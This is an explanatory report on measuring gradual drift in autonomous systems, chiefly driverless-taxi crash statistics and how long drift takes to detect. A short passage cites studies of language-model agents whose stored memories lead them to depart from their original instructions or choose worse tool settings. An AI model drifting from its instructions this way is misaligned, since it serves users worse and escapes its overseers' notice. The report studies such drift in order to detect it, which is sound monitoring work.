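# Detecting gradual drift in how autonomous systems make decisions: outcome measures and process measures

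## What gradual drift is and what can be measured

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and software agents, choose their actions without a person approving each one, and the way they choose can change after they enter service. *Gradual drift* is a change that happens in steps, each too small to stand out from ordinary variation. An operator or a regulator can look for it in any harm it causes, in close calls, or in the decisions themselves. People who work on safety disagree about which of these to trust most.

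In a hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis, a car turning left across oncoming traffic has to pick a gap between approaching vehicles, measured in seconds. In January the cars are as likely to take a 6.0-second gap as to let it pass. That break-even point falls by 0.05 seconds each month, and a year later it is 5.4 seconds.

The numbers are realistic. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a California study of 1,573 observations in which the median gap that human drivers accepted was 6 seconds, with 15 percent of accepted gaps below 4.1 seconds and 20 percent above 8.6. A twentieth of a second is too small to see against a spread that wide, so an engineer who compares March with February, or April with March, will find nothing. Only a comparison with January shows the change, so detecting drift depends heavily on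 the *reference period*, the stretch of past behaviour with which the engineer compares the present.

### A changed decision process and its look-alikes

The *decision process* is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses an action in a given situation. In symbols it is P(action | situation), the probability of each action given the situation. For a 5.5-second gap on a dry road with a clear view, the invented cars turn about 30 percent of the time in January and about 54 percent a year later. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has its own word for such a rule, a policy. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) separates deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state, from stochastic ones, which give each action with some probability. (Even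 a deterministic car will look stochastic to an observer who records the gap and leaves out the rain.)

The condition after the bar matters as much as the action before it. Research on left turns published by the US National Academies put the critical gap, roughly the shortest that a typical driver will take, between 4.7 and 7.5 seconds, depending on how the opposing turn lanes line up. Drivers wanted longer gaps where opposing left-turners blocked their view. If the taxi operator moves its cars from streets with poor views to streets with good ones, the average accepted gap will fall even though no car decides differently in any situation. The change is in the *situation mix*, which is how often the cars meet each kind of situation.

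The world can also start to respond differently to the same action. Oncoming drivers may stop slowing down for the taxis once they learn that the taxis usually wait, and a turn into a 5-second gap would then be more dangerous than it was. People do seem to treat autonomous cars differently from human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) used recordings from the driverless-taxi company Waymo to compare 706 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of an autonomous car with 3,172 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of another human, and reported that the gaps they accepted differed between the two groups.

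Machine learning has older names for two of these changes. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a software library for monitoring models, defines *covariate drift* as a change in the inputs a model receives while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. *Concept drift* is a change in that relation. During a pneumonia outbreak, for instance, a cough becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia than it was when the model learned from past patients. Both terms describe changes in the world while the model stays the same. For the taxis, covariate drift corresponds to a new mix of situations, and concept drift to oncoming drivers who react in a new way. The shrinking gaps are neither, because they come from a change in the model itself.

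The word "gradual" has a technical sense that can mislead. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines gradual drift as a period in which an old and a new pattern coexist while the new one slowly takes over, as would happen if the operator put new software on a few more taxis each week. It uses "incremental" drift for a single pattern that evolves continuously. The left-turn fleet shows incremental drift, which the paper describes as relevant but does not focus on.

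The usual statistical definition of drift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, whatever its cause. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, instead sort drift by its origin. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes plus some noise. In one of their examples, doctors give a treatment mainly to the sickest patients, and new patients are sicker on average than earlier ones. The observed link between treatment and recovery then changes, although the treatment works as well as before.

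They also prove that when a mechanism upstream of the final result changes, the probability of the result given its direct causes stays the same. For the taxis, this means a turn into a 5-second gap on a given street is as dangerous in December as in January, but the taxis make more such turns in December.

### Where drift comes from

Software updates are the obvious source of drift. The taxi operator might release a version each month that trims waiting time a little, and each version might pass a comparison with the one before. Retraining can also shorten waits without anyone asking for it. Nearly every tight turn in the fleet's own recordings ended well, so if the model is trained on those recordings, tight turns will count as good examples.

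Software agents can drift without being updated. In these programs, a language model carries out tasks using tools such as databases or email, and many keep notes from one task to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several ways these notes can go wrong. Repeated summarising removes detail, so the notes become inaccurate. A clumsy workaround that succeeded once can become routine. Accumulated biases can also lead an agent to depart from its original instructions.

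There is some experimental evidence of adaptation to users. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or thrift, and tasks where those traits should not have mattered. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. This is good evidence that memory can change decisions. However, the experiment compared two states of memory rather than following one memory as it grew, so it provides little evidence of how fast this happens in ordinary use.

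*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) comes closest to describing gradual drift, in which individually minor changes add up over hundreds of interactions. One example is a financial agent whose language gradually shifts from emphasizing risk to emphasizing opportunity. The paper's figures come from simulation, so they are less useful than the idea itself.

Detecting drift is separate from judging it, because drift can be harmful, harmless or beneficial, whether or not it was intended. The taxi engineers may have wanted shorter gaps, since a car that passes up every 6-second gap holds up the traffic behind it. If the January cars were overcautious, the first months of drift could do no harm or even prevent some rear-end crashes, but the same trend could become dangerous by the following winter.

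*RADE* (2026), a framework for systems built on language models, computes the share of requests on which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the request to a person. A share above zero is a reason to inspect those requests, since the new outcomes may be better or worse. The car industry's equivalent is *replay*, which runs a new version of a system on recorded situations to see whether it decides differently. If September's software takes gaps in traffic that January's software declined at the same recorded intersections, a change in the mix of situations cannot explain the difference. Because the recorded traffic cannot react to a turn that never took place, replay shows the new decision, but its consequences have to be modelled.

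### From decision to harm

A short formula connects all of this to crashes:

$$\text{harm rate} = \sum_{s} f(s) \times u(s) \times h(s)$$

Here s ranges over the kinds of situation, f(s) is how often s occurs, u(s) is the chance of an unsafe decision in s, and h(s) is the chance that an unsafe decision in s leads to harm. The formula leaves out harm that follows a safe decision, such as when someone runs into a taxi that is waiting properly.

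Road-safety research has a more general version. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, write the joint probability of background conditions u, an evasive action x and an outcome y as

$$P(y, x, u) = P(y \mid x, u)\, P(x \mid u)\, P(u)$$

Their x is something like braking, but the same factoring works when x is the decision to turn, in which case P(x | u) is the decision process. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) lays out the parallel terms in the car-safety standard ISO 21448: exposure to a situation, hazardous behaviour, controllability (whether anyone can still avert the harm) and severity.

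This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors interact. An unsafe decision is a turn into a gap of under 5 seconds, and the taxis meet such gaps at intersections with either a clear or a blocked view. All counts are per million miles. Miles are the *exposure* here, the amount of activity over which events are counted. Hours or decisions can also serve as the exposure.

| Case | Short gaps met (clear / blocked) | Share taken (clear / blocked) | Crashes per gap taken (clear / blocked) | Unsafe turns | Crashes |
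|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8,000 / 2,000 | 2% / 1% | 1 in 2,000 / 1 in 500 | 180 | 0.12 |
| September, decision process has drifted | 8,000 / 2,000 | 4% / 2% | 1 in 2,000 / 1 in 500 | 360 | 0.24 |
| No drift, more blocked views | 5,000 / 5,000 | 2% / 1% | 1 in 2,000 / 1 in 500 | 150 | 0.15 |
| No drift, oncoming drivers brake less | 8,000 / 2,000 | 2% / 1% | 1 in 1,000 / 1 in 250 | 180 | 0.24 |
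| Drift, oncoming drivers brake more | 8,000 / 2,000 | 4% / 2% | 1 in 4,000 / 1 in 1,000 | 360 | 0.12 |

Crashes double when the taxis drive more aggressively, but also when the taxis don't change and other drivers become careless. With more blocked views, unsafe turns become rarer while crashes become more common. In the bottom row, the taxis take twice as many short gaps as in January, but the crash rate is unchanged because other people compensate for the added risk.

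An *outcome measure* is a count or rate of final results, such as crashes per million miles or tasks passed, and reflects the product of all three factors. A *process measure* describes the decisions themselves and corresponds to the middle factor, u(s). Examples are the share of short gaps taken and the share of stopped school buses that a car passes illegally. The choice of exposure matters. In the row with more blocked views, unsafe turns per million miles fall from 180 to 150 although the cars decide exactly as before, while the share taken at each kind of intersection does not change. For software agents, *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly distinguishes action drift, a stored memory's effect on the next decision, from outcome drift, its effect on security and on the later task.

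A *surrogate event* is an event short of harm that people count in place of harm. It results from a decision and could lead to a crash, as when a taxi turns into a short gap and the oncoming driver has to brake hard. The National Academies' *Development of Analysis Methods Using Recent Data* (2012) compares two definitions. A traffic conflict is an encounter in which road users would risk colliding if they kept moving as they were. A near crash also requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the limit of what the vehicle can do.

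Two braking events on a freeway show how conflicts can differ in severity. In the first, the following driver braked at 6.5 feet per second squared and needed 6.2 to avoid a collision. In the second, the following driver braked at 17.3 and needed 17.1. Both drivers narrowly avoided a collision and both events count as conflicts, but only the second was close to a near crash. The estimated chance that the event could have ended in a collision was zero for the first and about 14 percent for the second.

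Safety engineers often sort measures into *lagging* and *leading*. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), written for the British transport department, classes collisions as lagging because the harm has already happened. Near misses and safety-related violations, such as running a red light, are leading because they are proxies for harm that may come. Leading measures therefore include both surrogate events and process measures. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, likewise recommends recording crashes, traffic violations and the space a car keeps around itself.

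Calling an indicator "leading", however, implies that it predicts later outcomes, and that claim needs evidence. Perren and colleagues say that the correlation between their leading indicators and risk has not yet been established. *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)* (2020) raises the same issue for crashes alone, noting that minor crashes can predict severe ones if the ratio between them is known, but that the ratio for human drivers may not hold for self-driving cars.

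A monitor compares a measure's current value with its value in the reference period and raises an alarm when the two differ by enough. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the drift to that alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is how often the monitor raises an alarm when there is no drift. For any one measure, a more sensitive setting shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In the invented fleet, September's drift adds 180 unsafe turns and 0.12 crashes per million miles, which is why much of the argument concerns detection delay.

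Those who favour outcome measures hold that the rate of harm is the proper test of a system, because harm is what everyone wants to prevent. If a system's decisions change while the rate of harm stays the same, they see no failure to report.

Supporters of surrogate events argue that crashes are too rare to wait for. They say near misses happen far more often and share many of the same causes, so counting them gives warning while there is still time to act.

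Supporters of process measures argue that a change in how a system makes decisions appears earliest and most directly in the decisions themselves. They think a steady crash rate may be due more to luck, easier streets or other drivers' caution than to the system staying the same.

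## The case for judging a system by its outcomes

Police and road agencies have long judged drivers and roads by crashes, and people who favour outcome measures want to judge driverless cars the same way. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway-safety offices, said in July 2026 that people should judge these technologies by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than one viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive.

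Crash counts measure harm directly and also reflect causes that nobody thought to monitor. An engineer worried about left turns will measure the gaps in oncoming traffic that the car turns through, but that measure will miss a car that has started stopping in the road for no good reason. If another driver hits the stopped car, the count includes the crash. Waymo makes this point about its own published figures, which include such collisions regardless of who was at fault.

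Crashes also allow a comparison with human drivers. Police have recorded human crashes for decades, but nobody records the gaps in traffic that every driver in Phoenix accepts.

Supporters also think a good crash rate is harder to fake than a completed checklist. A developer can tune a car to pass known tests, but an injury leaves records with police, hospitals and insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) assumed that no fatal driverless crash went unreported in 2021–2024, because the media would have covered it. That assumption is reasonable for deaths but less so for less serious harm. The study cites a 2024 federal consent order with Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, which had failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian.

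### How a driverless crash rate is built

The basic formula is simple:

$$\text{crash rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles involved in crashes of a given kind}}{\text{miles driven}}$$

The difficulty is in making both parts mean the same thing for driverless cars and for people.

The data on driverless crashes come from reports that companies have had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021 under a federal order, the Standing General Order. Waymo sorts its own reports by result: any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, or a serious injury or death. An injury to anyone in the crash counts, including a pedestrian or someone in another car. The company leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or wasn't hit by anything and didn't hit anything, because police databases also exclude such vehicles.

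The formula counts crashed vehicles because counting crashes would understate how often human drivers crash. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed once in 100. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human figure of 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it was.

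Waymo publishes its "rider-only" mileage, the miles its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat. The human benchmark comes from state crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

People don't report every crash, so the count of human drivers' crashes needs a correction. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes aren't reported to police. Dividing the recorded count by 0.68 corrects for this and raises it by about 47 percent. The estimate is national, and underreporting may vary by city. Waymo doesn't correct the human counts of airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look somewhat worse in those comparisons than they should.

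The last adjustment concerns where people drive. Taxi trips cluster in dense districts, which have more crashes per mile than the suburbs. A *dynamic benchmark* weights the human crash rate in each small area by the fleet's share of miles there:

$$\text{benchmark} = \sum_{a} w(a) \times r(a)$$

Here w(a) is the share of the fleet's miles driven in area a, and r(a) is the human crash rate in that area. Waymo (2025) reported in its release notes that this weighting raised the human injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the airbag benchmark from 1.45 to 1.71.

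### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues instead accounted for underreporting by removing the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, and left the police records of human drivers' crashes unadjusted.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates (General Motors and Cruise each had to report every Cruise crash), and removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, involved a car under human control or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

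For each of these crashes, the three researchers read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They included every "maybe", which made the driverless cars' record look worse, for a total of 159 crashes: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies.

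In 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes, the car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81 percent lower than the human rate of 1.49.

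The cities differed a good deal:

| City | Waymo 2023 | Waymo 2024 | Humans 2023 | Humans 2024 | Waymo against humans, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.53 | 0.96 | 4.56 | 5.55 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 2.44 | 1.41 | 2.72 | 2.03 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0 | 1.19 | 4.09 | 3.93 | 71% lower |
| Austin | no service | 3.60 | not compared | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 1.75 | 1.18 | 4.09 | 4.02 | 68% lower |

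*Crash involvements per million miles, from Teoh and colleagues. The whole period also includes 2021 and 2022.*

The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate.

The small difference in San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting may explain it, and Waymo has noted that California police records miss many crashes that only damage property. Missing records would make human drivers look safer than they are. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles is in the same state and shows a gap of 71 percent.

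### Waymo's latest comparison

Waymo's published figures through June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles. The company reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It also reported 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

In these figures, Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes is largest in San Francisco, at 90 percent, and smallest in Los Angeles, at 65 percent, among the five cities. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a smaller advantage in San Francisco, about 76 percent. Much of the difference comes from the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, whereas Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and isn't adjusted for unreported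 crashes. Waymo made that adjustment and gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive.

Two quite different methods thus indicate that the cars crash less than people do, though their estimates of how much less differ. Together they are good evidence of a lower crash rate, but both depend on Waymo's reports of its own mileage.

### Safer than people, or changed since spring?

A comparison with human drivers is of little use for detecting drift, partly because the published totals are cumulative. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 50 million between then and the end of June. If its injury-crash rate had doubled in those three months, the cumulative figure would have fallen from 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers to about 79 percent fewer. Few readers would notice the change, and those who did might attribute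 it to chance.

Comparing a fleet with human drivers can also miss drift, because the fleet's injury rate is so much lower. If that rate doubled permanently, the cars would still have 64 percent fewer injury crashes than people. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". To detect drift, an analyst needs to compare the fleet with its own past. This is statistically harder because one fleet's spring and autumn crash counts are both small, whereas the human count is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty.

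Most of Waymo's safety-impact research pools every software version, because splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. Waymo calls the safety of new releases an equally important question and answers it separately, by evaluating each candidate version before release.

Some people treat outcome figures as evidence of stability. Teoh and colleagues compared their estimate of 68 percent with earlier estimates of 64 percent for Google's cars and 55 percent for Waymo's, and concluded that the company is maintaining its level of safety. The agreement is broadly reassuring, but the studies counted different crashes in different places, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate change in either direction.

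The same problem can make a system's safety appear to decline. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a team at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023. The current figure is 0.67, more than 60 percent higher, but the earlier rate is based on about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, and Waymo has since widened its definition of an injury crash and entered new cities.

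### False signs of change, and how to remove them

Raw counts are the easiest outcome measure to misread. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its miles more than quadrupled and its crash rate fell by a third. Cruise's driverless crashes fell from 38 to zero over the same two years because the company stopped driverless service in October 2023. Dividing crashes by miles driven corrects the comparison for Waymo, but this is impossible for Cruise, Zoox and the rest, which publish little or no mileage data and are not required to by any federal rule. A rise in one of their crash counts could therefore reflect either worse driving or more miles.

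Even a proper rate can change when a fleet expands. Los Angeles and Austin made up 1.5 percent of Waymo's driverless miles in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024. A *stratified* rate is calculated separately for each city, and an analyst can then combine the city rates using fixed shares of mileage. Using the 2023 shares, Waymo's overall rate for 2024 is 1.08 instead of 1.18. Expansion therefore hid a little of any improvement since 2023, but the counts are so small that the whole fall in the rate could be due to chance.

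The same method works for types of road. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only, and the company plans to report freeways separately once it has driven enough miles on them. Mixing the two would change the crash rate even if the cars drove as before. The method also works for types of crash, so outcome measures can help show where a problem lies. For example, Waymo lists 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. Finer strata each contain fewer crashes, which makes their crash rates less precise.

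A fleet's advantage over human drivers can change because the human crash rate changes. In Phoenix, the official estimate of human mileage fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate rose by 22 percent. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting. If Waymo's Phoenix crash rate had stayed at its 2023 level, its advantage over human drivers would still have grown from 66 to 72 percent. An analyst can avoid mistaking such a change for drift by also tracking the fleet's own crash rate.

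Dynamic benchmarks account for a fleet's move to harder or easier streets. The benchmark rises or falls with the fleet's routes, so a move downtown no longer looks like worse driving. But switching to such a benchmark makes results from before and after the switch hard to compare. For a fleet with 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's switch in October 2024 would have changed the result from 73 percent fewer crashes than human drivers to 79 percent fewer, with no change in the fleet's driving. In the same release, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity, which reclassified a handful of old crashes as injury crashes. Recalculating the earlier periods under the new rules solves the problem, and Waymo publishes crash-by-crash files that let outsiders do so.

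The largest break in the crash data came on June 16, 2025, when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect. Until then, companies had to report crashes with any property damage. According to Waymo, the new rule generally requires them to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage. They must still report smaller crashes if only one vehicle was involved or if the driverless car struck something.

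The number of reports should therefore fall even if nothing on the road has changed. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of the 736 crashes they studied too minor for a police report, which suggests that the fall could be large. The number should also fall because, according to a notice in the Federal Register, multiple companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they hold different information.

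Under the uneven threshold, a crash in which another car lightly bumps a driverless car may now drop out of the data, while one in which the driverless car does the bumping stays in. The share of reported crashes in which the driverless car struck something will therefore tend to rise, and an analyst who missed the rule change could mistake this for more aggressive driving.

Waymo responded by dropping its comparison for crashes with any property damage, since no human benchmark has the same uneven rule. It kept the injury, airbag and police-reported outcomes, which it doesn't expect the change to affect. The strongest reply that supporters of outcome measures have to complaints about shifting definitions is that some outcomes, such as whether an airbag deployed, don't depend on the reporting form.

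Counting airbag crashes also helps when some cars are empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was inside the Waymo. Only 6 of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with someone inside. If a company starts to run more empty miles between passengers, its injury rate could fall without any change in how the cars drive. A Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so if injuries fell more than airbag crashes did, that would be a reason to check how many cars were empty.

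These corrections need data that outsiders mostly lack. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The institute's study shows why, since three people had to read hundreds of crash descriptions and the results came out 19 months after the last crash they covered. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash and to make every company report its miles by month and place, separating driverless from supervised driving. With those figures, anyone could calculate a crash rate for each fleet, city and month.

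## How long a gradual change takes to show in crash counts

Even with complete monthly figures, crash rates go up and down by chance. A fleet that averages 13 crashes a month will have 9 in some months and 17 in others, even if its cars drive no differently. An analyst has to count enough crashes to tell a real rise from this variation, and that takes time. The delays below are this report's own calculations from textbook formulas and published crash rates, and they do not appear in the cited studies.

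### A sudden rise

The easiest change to detect is a single jump, in which the crash rate rises on one day and stays at its new level. Gradual drift is harder to detect, but the reasoning starts the same way.

Statisticians usually treat crashes as a *Poisson count*, the number of events that occur when the average rate is constant and no event affects another. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly n crashes is

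$$P(n) = \frac{\mu^n e^{-\mu}}{n!}$$

The standard deviation of such a count is √μ. For a fleet with 100 expected crashes per period, the standard deviation is 10, and the count will fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 periods out of 20.

This model, which ISO 21448 uses in one of its examples, assumes that events are independent and that their expected number is constant and proportional to the amount of driving (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that software updates and changing conditions can break these assumptions, but still describes the model as a useful approximation.

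Assuming a constant crash rate does no harm, because that is the hypothesis being tested when looking for drift. The assumption that crashes are independent matters more. If one rainstorm or one faulty map causes several crashes in a week, the standard deviation of the counts will exceed √μ, and the delays below will be underestimates. For example, if the variance is 1.5 times the mean, an analyst needs 50% more crashes.

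Let M be the number of crashes the fleet would expect during the test at its old rate. If the rate rises by a factor r, it should expect rM instead. Taking square roots simplifies the comparison, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the average. Measured in standard deviations, the rise is then

$$2\left(\sqrt{rM} - \sqrt{M}\right) = 2\sqrt{M}\left(\sqrt{r} - 1\right)$$

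To detect the rise reliably, this has to reach z_a + z_b. The first number, z_a, limits false alarms. It is 1.96 for a test that looks for change in either direction and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The second, z_b, sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a rise that is real. It is 0.84 for 80 percent power. Solving for M gives

$$M = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2}{4\left(\sqrt{r} - 1\right)^2}$$

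For a 20 percent rise, r is 1.2 and M is about 215 crashes. Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo vehicles in 2021–2024. At that rate, the fleet has to drive about 168 million miles.

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, the delays are:

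| Rise in crash rate | Crashes expected at the old rate | Miles needed | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 824 | 644 million | 3.2 years |
| 20% | 215 | 168 million | 10 months |
| 50% | 39 | 30 million | 2 months |
| 100% | 11 | 9 million | 16 days |

Crash counts are therefore quite good at revealing a sudden, serious failure. If an update doubled the crash rate, Waymo could expect to detect the increase within weeks. Detecting a 10 percent rise would take more than three years, and by then the cars would probably be running very different software.

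These times depend heavily on the mileage figure. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo covers about two million driverless miles a week, or 26 million a quarter, but also that its total has grown by 50 million miles since the previous safety report. The larger figure is more trustworthy because it is the difference between two published totals. Using the smaller one would nearly double the fleet's apparent crash rate.

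### The choice of outcome

The number of crashes needed to detect a rise depends only on the size of the rise, so the wait is shorter for common outcomes than for rare ones. The most common outcome on record is any crash that Waymo must report to the federal government. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) counted 648 of these crashes in four cities over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.59 per million miles.

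The most serious crashes are also the rarest. Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That implies about three such crashes in 271 million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Miles to detect a 20% rise | Time at 50 million miles a quarter |
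|---|---|---|---|
| Any federally reported crash | 5.59 | 39 million | 2 months |
| Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 168 million | 10 months |
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 321 million | 19 months |
| Crash with serious injury or death | about 0.01 | about 19 billion | almost a century |

A rise in minor crashes would show up quickly in a count of all reported crashes, but it would not necessarily mean that more people will be hurt. Most reported crashes are minor. Only about 10.7 percent of those reported between June 2025 and May 2026 involved any injury, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026).

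### The 2016 estimates

The best-known calculation of this kind is in a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and had 11 crashes.

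| What the driving would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

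Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which was larger than any fleet they knew of. It would drive about 22 million miles a year and take 7.3 years to reach the 161 million miles needed to show a 20 percent lower injury rate. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars and drives about 200 million miles a year, so it covers that distance in about ten months.

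The estimates for deaths are much less outdated. Waymo would still need about 55 years to drive eleven billion miles, and Clubic reports that the company hasn't driven enough to publish separate figures for fatal crashes. The 275-million-mile figure, which looks within reach, assumes no deaths at all. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and died after another car struck him.

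Kalra and Paddock asked whether a fleet is safer than people, but their formula also works for a fleet that gets worse. With the same error rates as above, it requires about 235 crashes to detect a 20 percent rise, close to the 215 from the square-root method. They also noted that changes become harder to verify as the cars improve. If Waymo halved its crash rate to 0.64 per million miles, a later 20 percent rise would take 337 million miles to detect instead of 168 million.

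### An uncertain starting point

All of these figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the analyst knew the old crash rate exactly. Kalra and Paddock made the same assumption about the crash rate of human drivers and warned that a more realistic test would need more miles. An analyst can calculate the extra miles needed when comparing a fleet with its own small past record.

If M_past and M_now are the crashes expected at the old rate in the reference period and in the present period, the condition becomes

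$$\frac{1}{M_{past}} + \frac{1}{M_{now}} = \frac{1}{M}$$

where M is the number from the earlier formula. To detect a 20 percent rise by comparing two equally long periods, the analyst needs about 431 expected crashes in each, or 337 million miles before the change and another 337 million after it.

A short reference period can make a small rise in the crash rate impossible to detect reliably. The rate of 1.28 comes from 64 crashes. Because 1/64 is larger than 1/215, no amount of later driving would be enough to detect a 20 percent rise from that baseline with 80 percent power. Even with unlimited later data, the smallest rise an analyst could detect with the same power is about 38 percent.

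### Dilution

Drift in one kind of decision can disappear among crashes that have nothing to do with it. If a manoeuvre accounts for a share p of all crashes, and crashes from that manoeuvre rise by a factor q, the total rises by a factor of

$$r = 1 + p(q - 1)$$

Suppose left turns across traffic cause 5 percent of a fleet's crashes and become 20 percent more dangerous. The total number of crashes then rises by 1 percent. Detecting that increase would require about 79,000 crashes, or 62 billion miles of driving, which would take Waymo about 300 years.

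A share of 5 percent is realistic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a 2026 newsletter article, reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Hit from behind at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Hit from behind while moving | 13 |
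| Hit from behind while giving way | 6 |
| Hit from behind while picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Speeding car ran into a line of stopped cars | 1 |
| Stopped Waymo hit from another direction | 12 |
| Moving Waymo hit by someone else | 12 |
| Waymo not hit at all | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

The review attributes none of the 78 crashes to a Waymo turning into too short a gap. Fault was mixed or unclear in four crashes, about 5 percent, which had little in common. They involved a passenger who climbed out of a moving car, a cyclist who rode into a stopped car, a sudden manoeuvre around a dog, and a child struck near a school. Drift that affected only one of these situations would hardly show in the total number of crashes.

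Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other drivers rear-ended Waymos only 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. As a fleet causes fewer crashes, other people's mistakes cause a larger share of the remaining ones.

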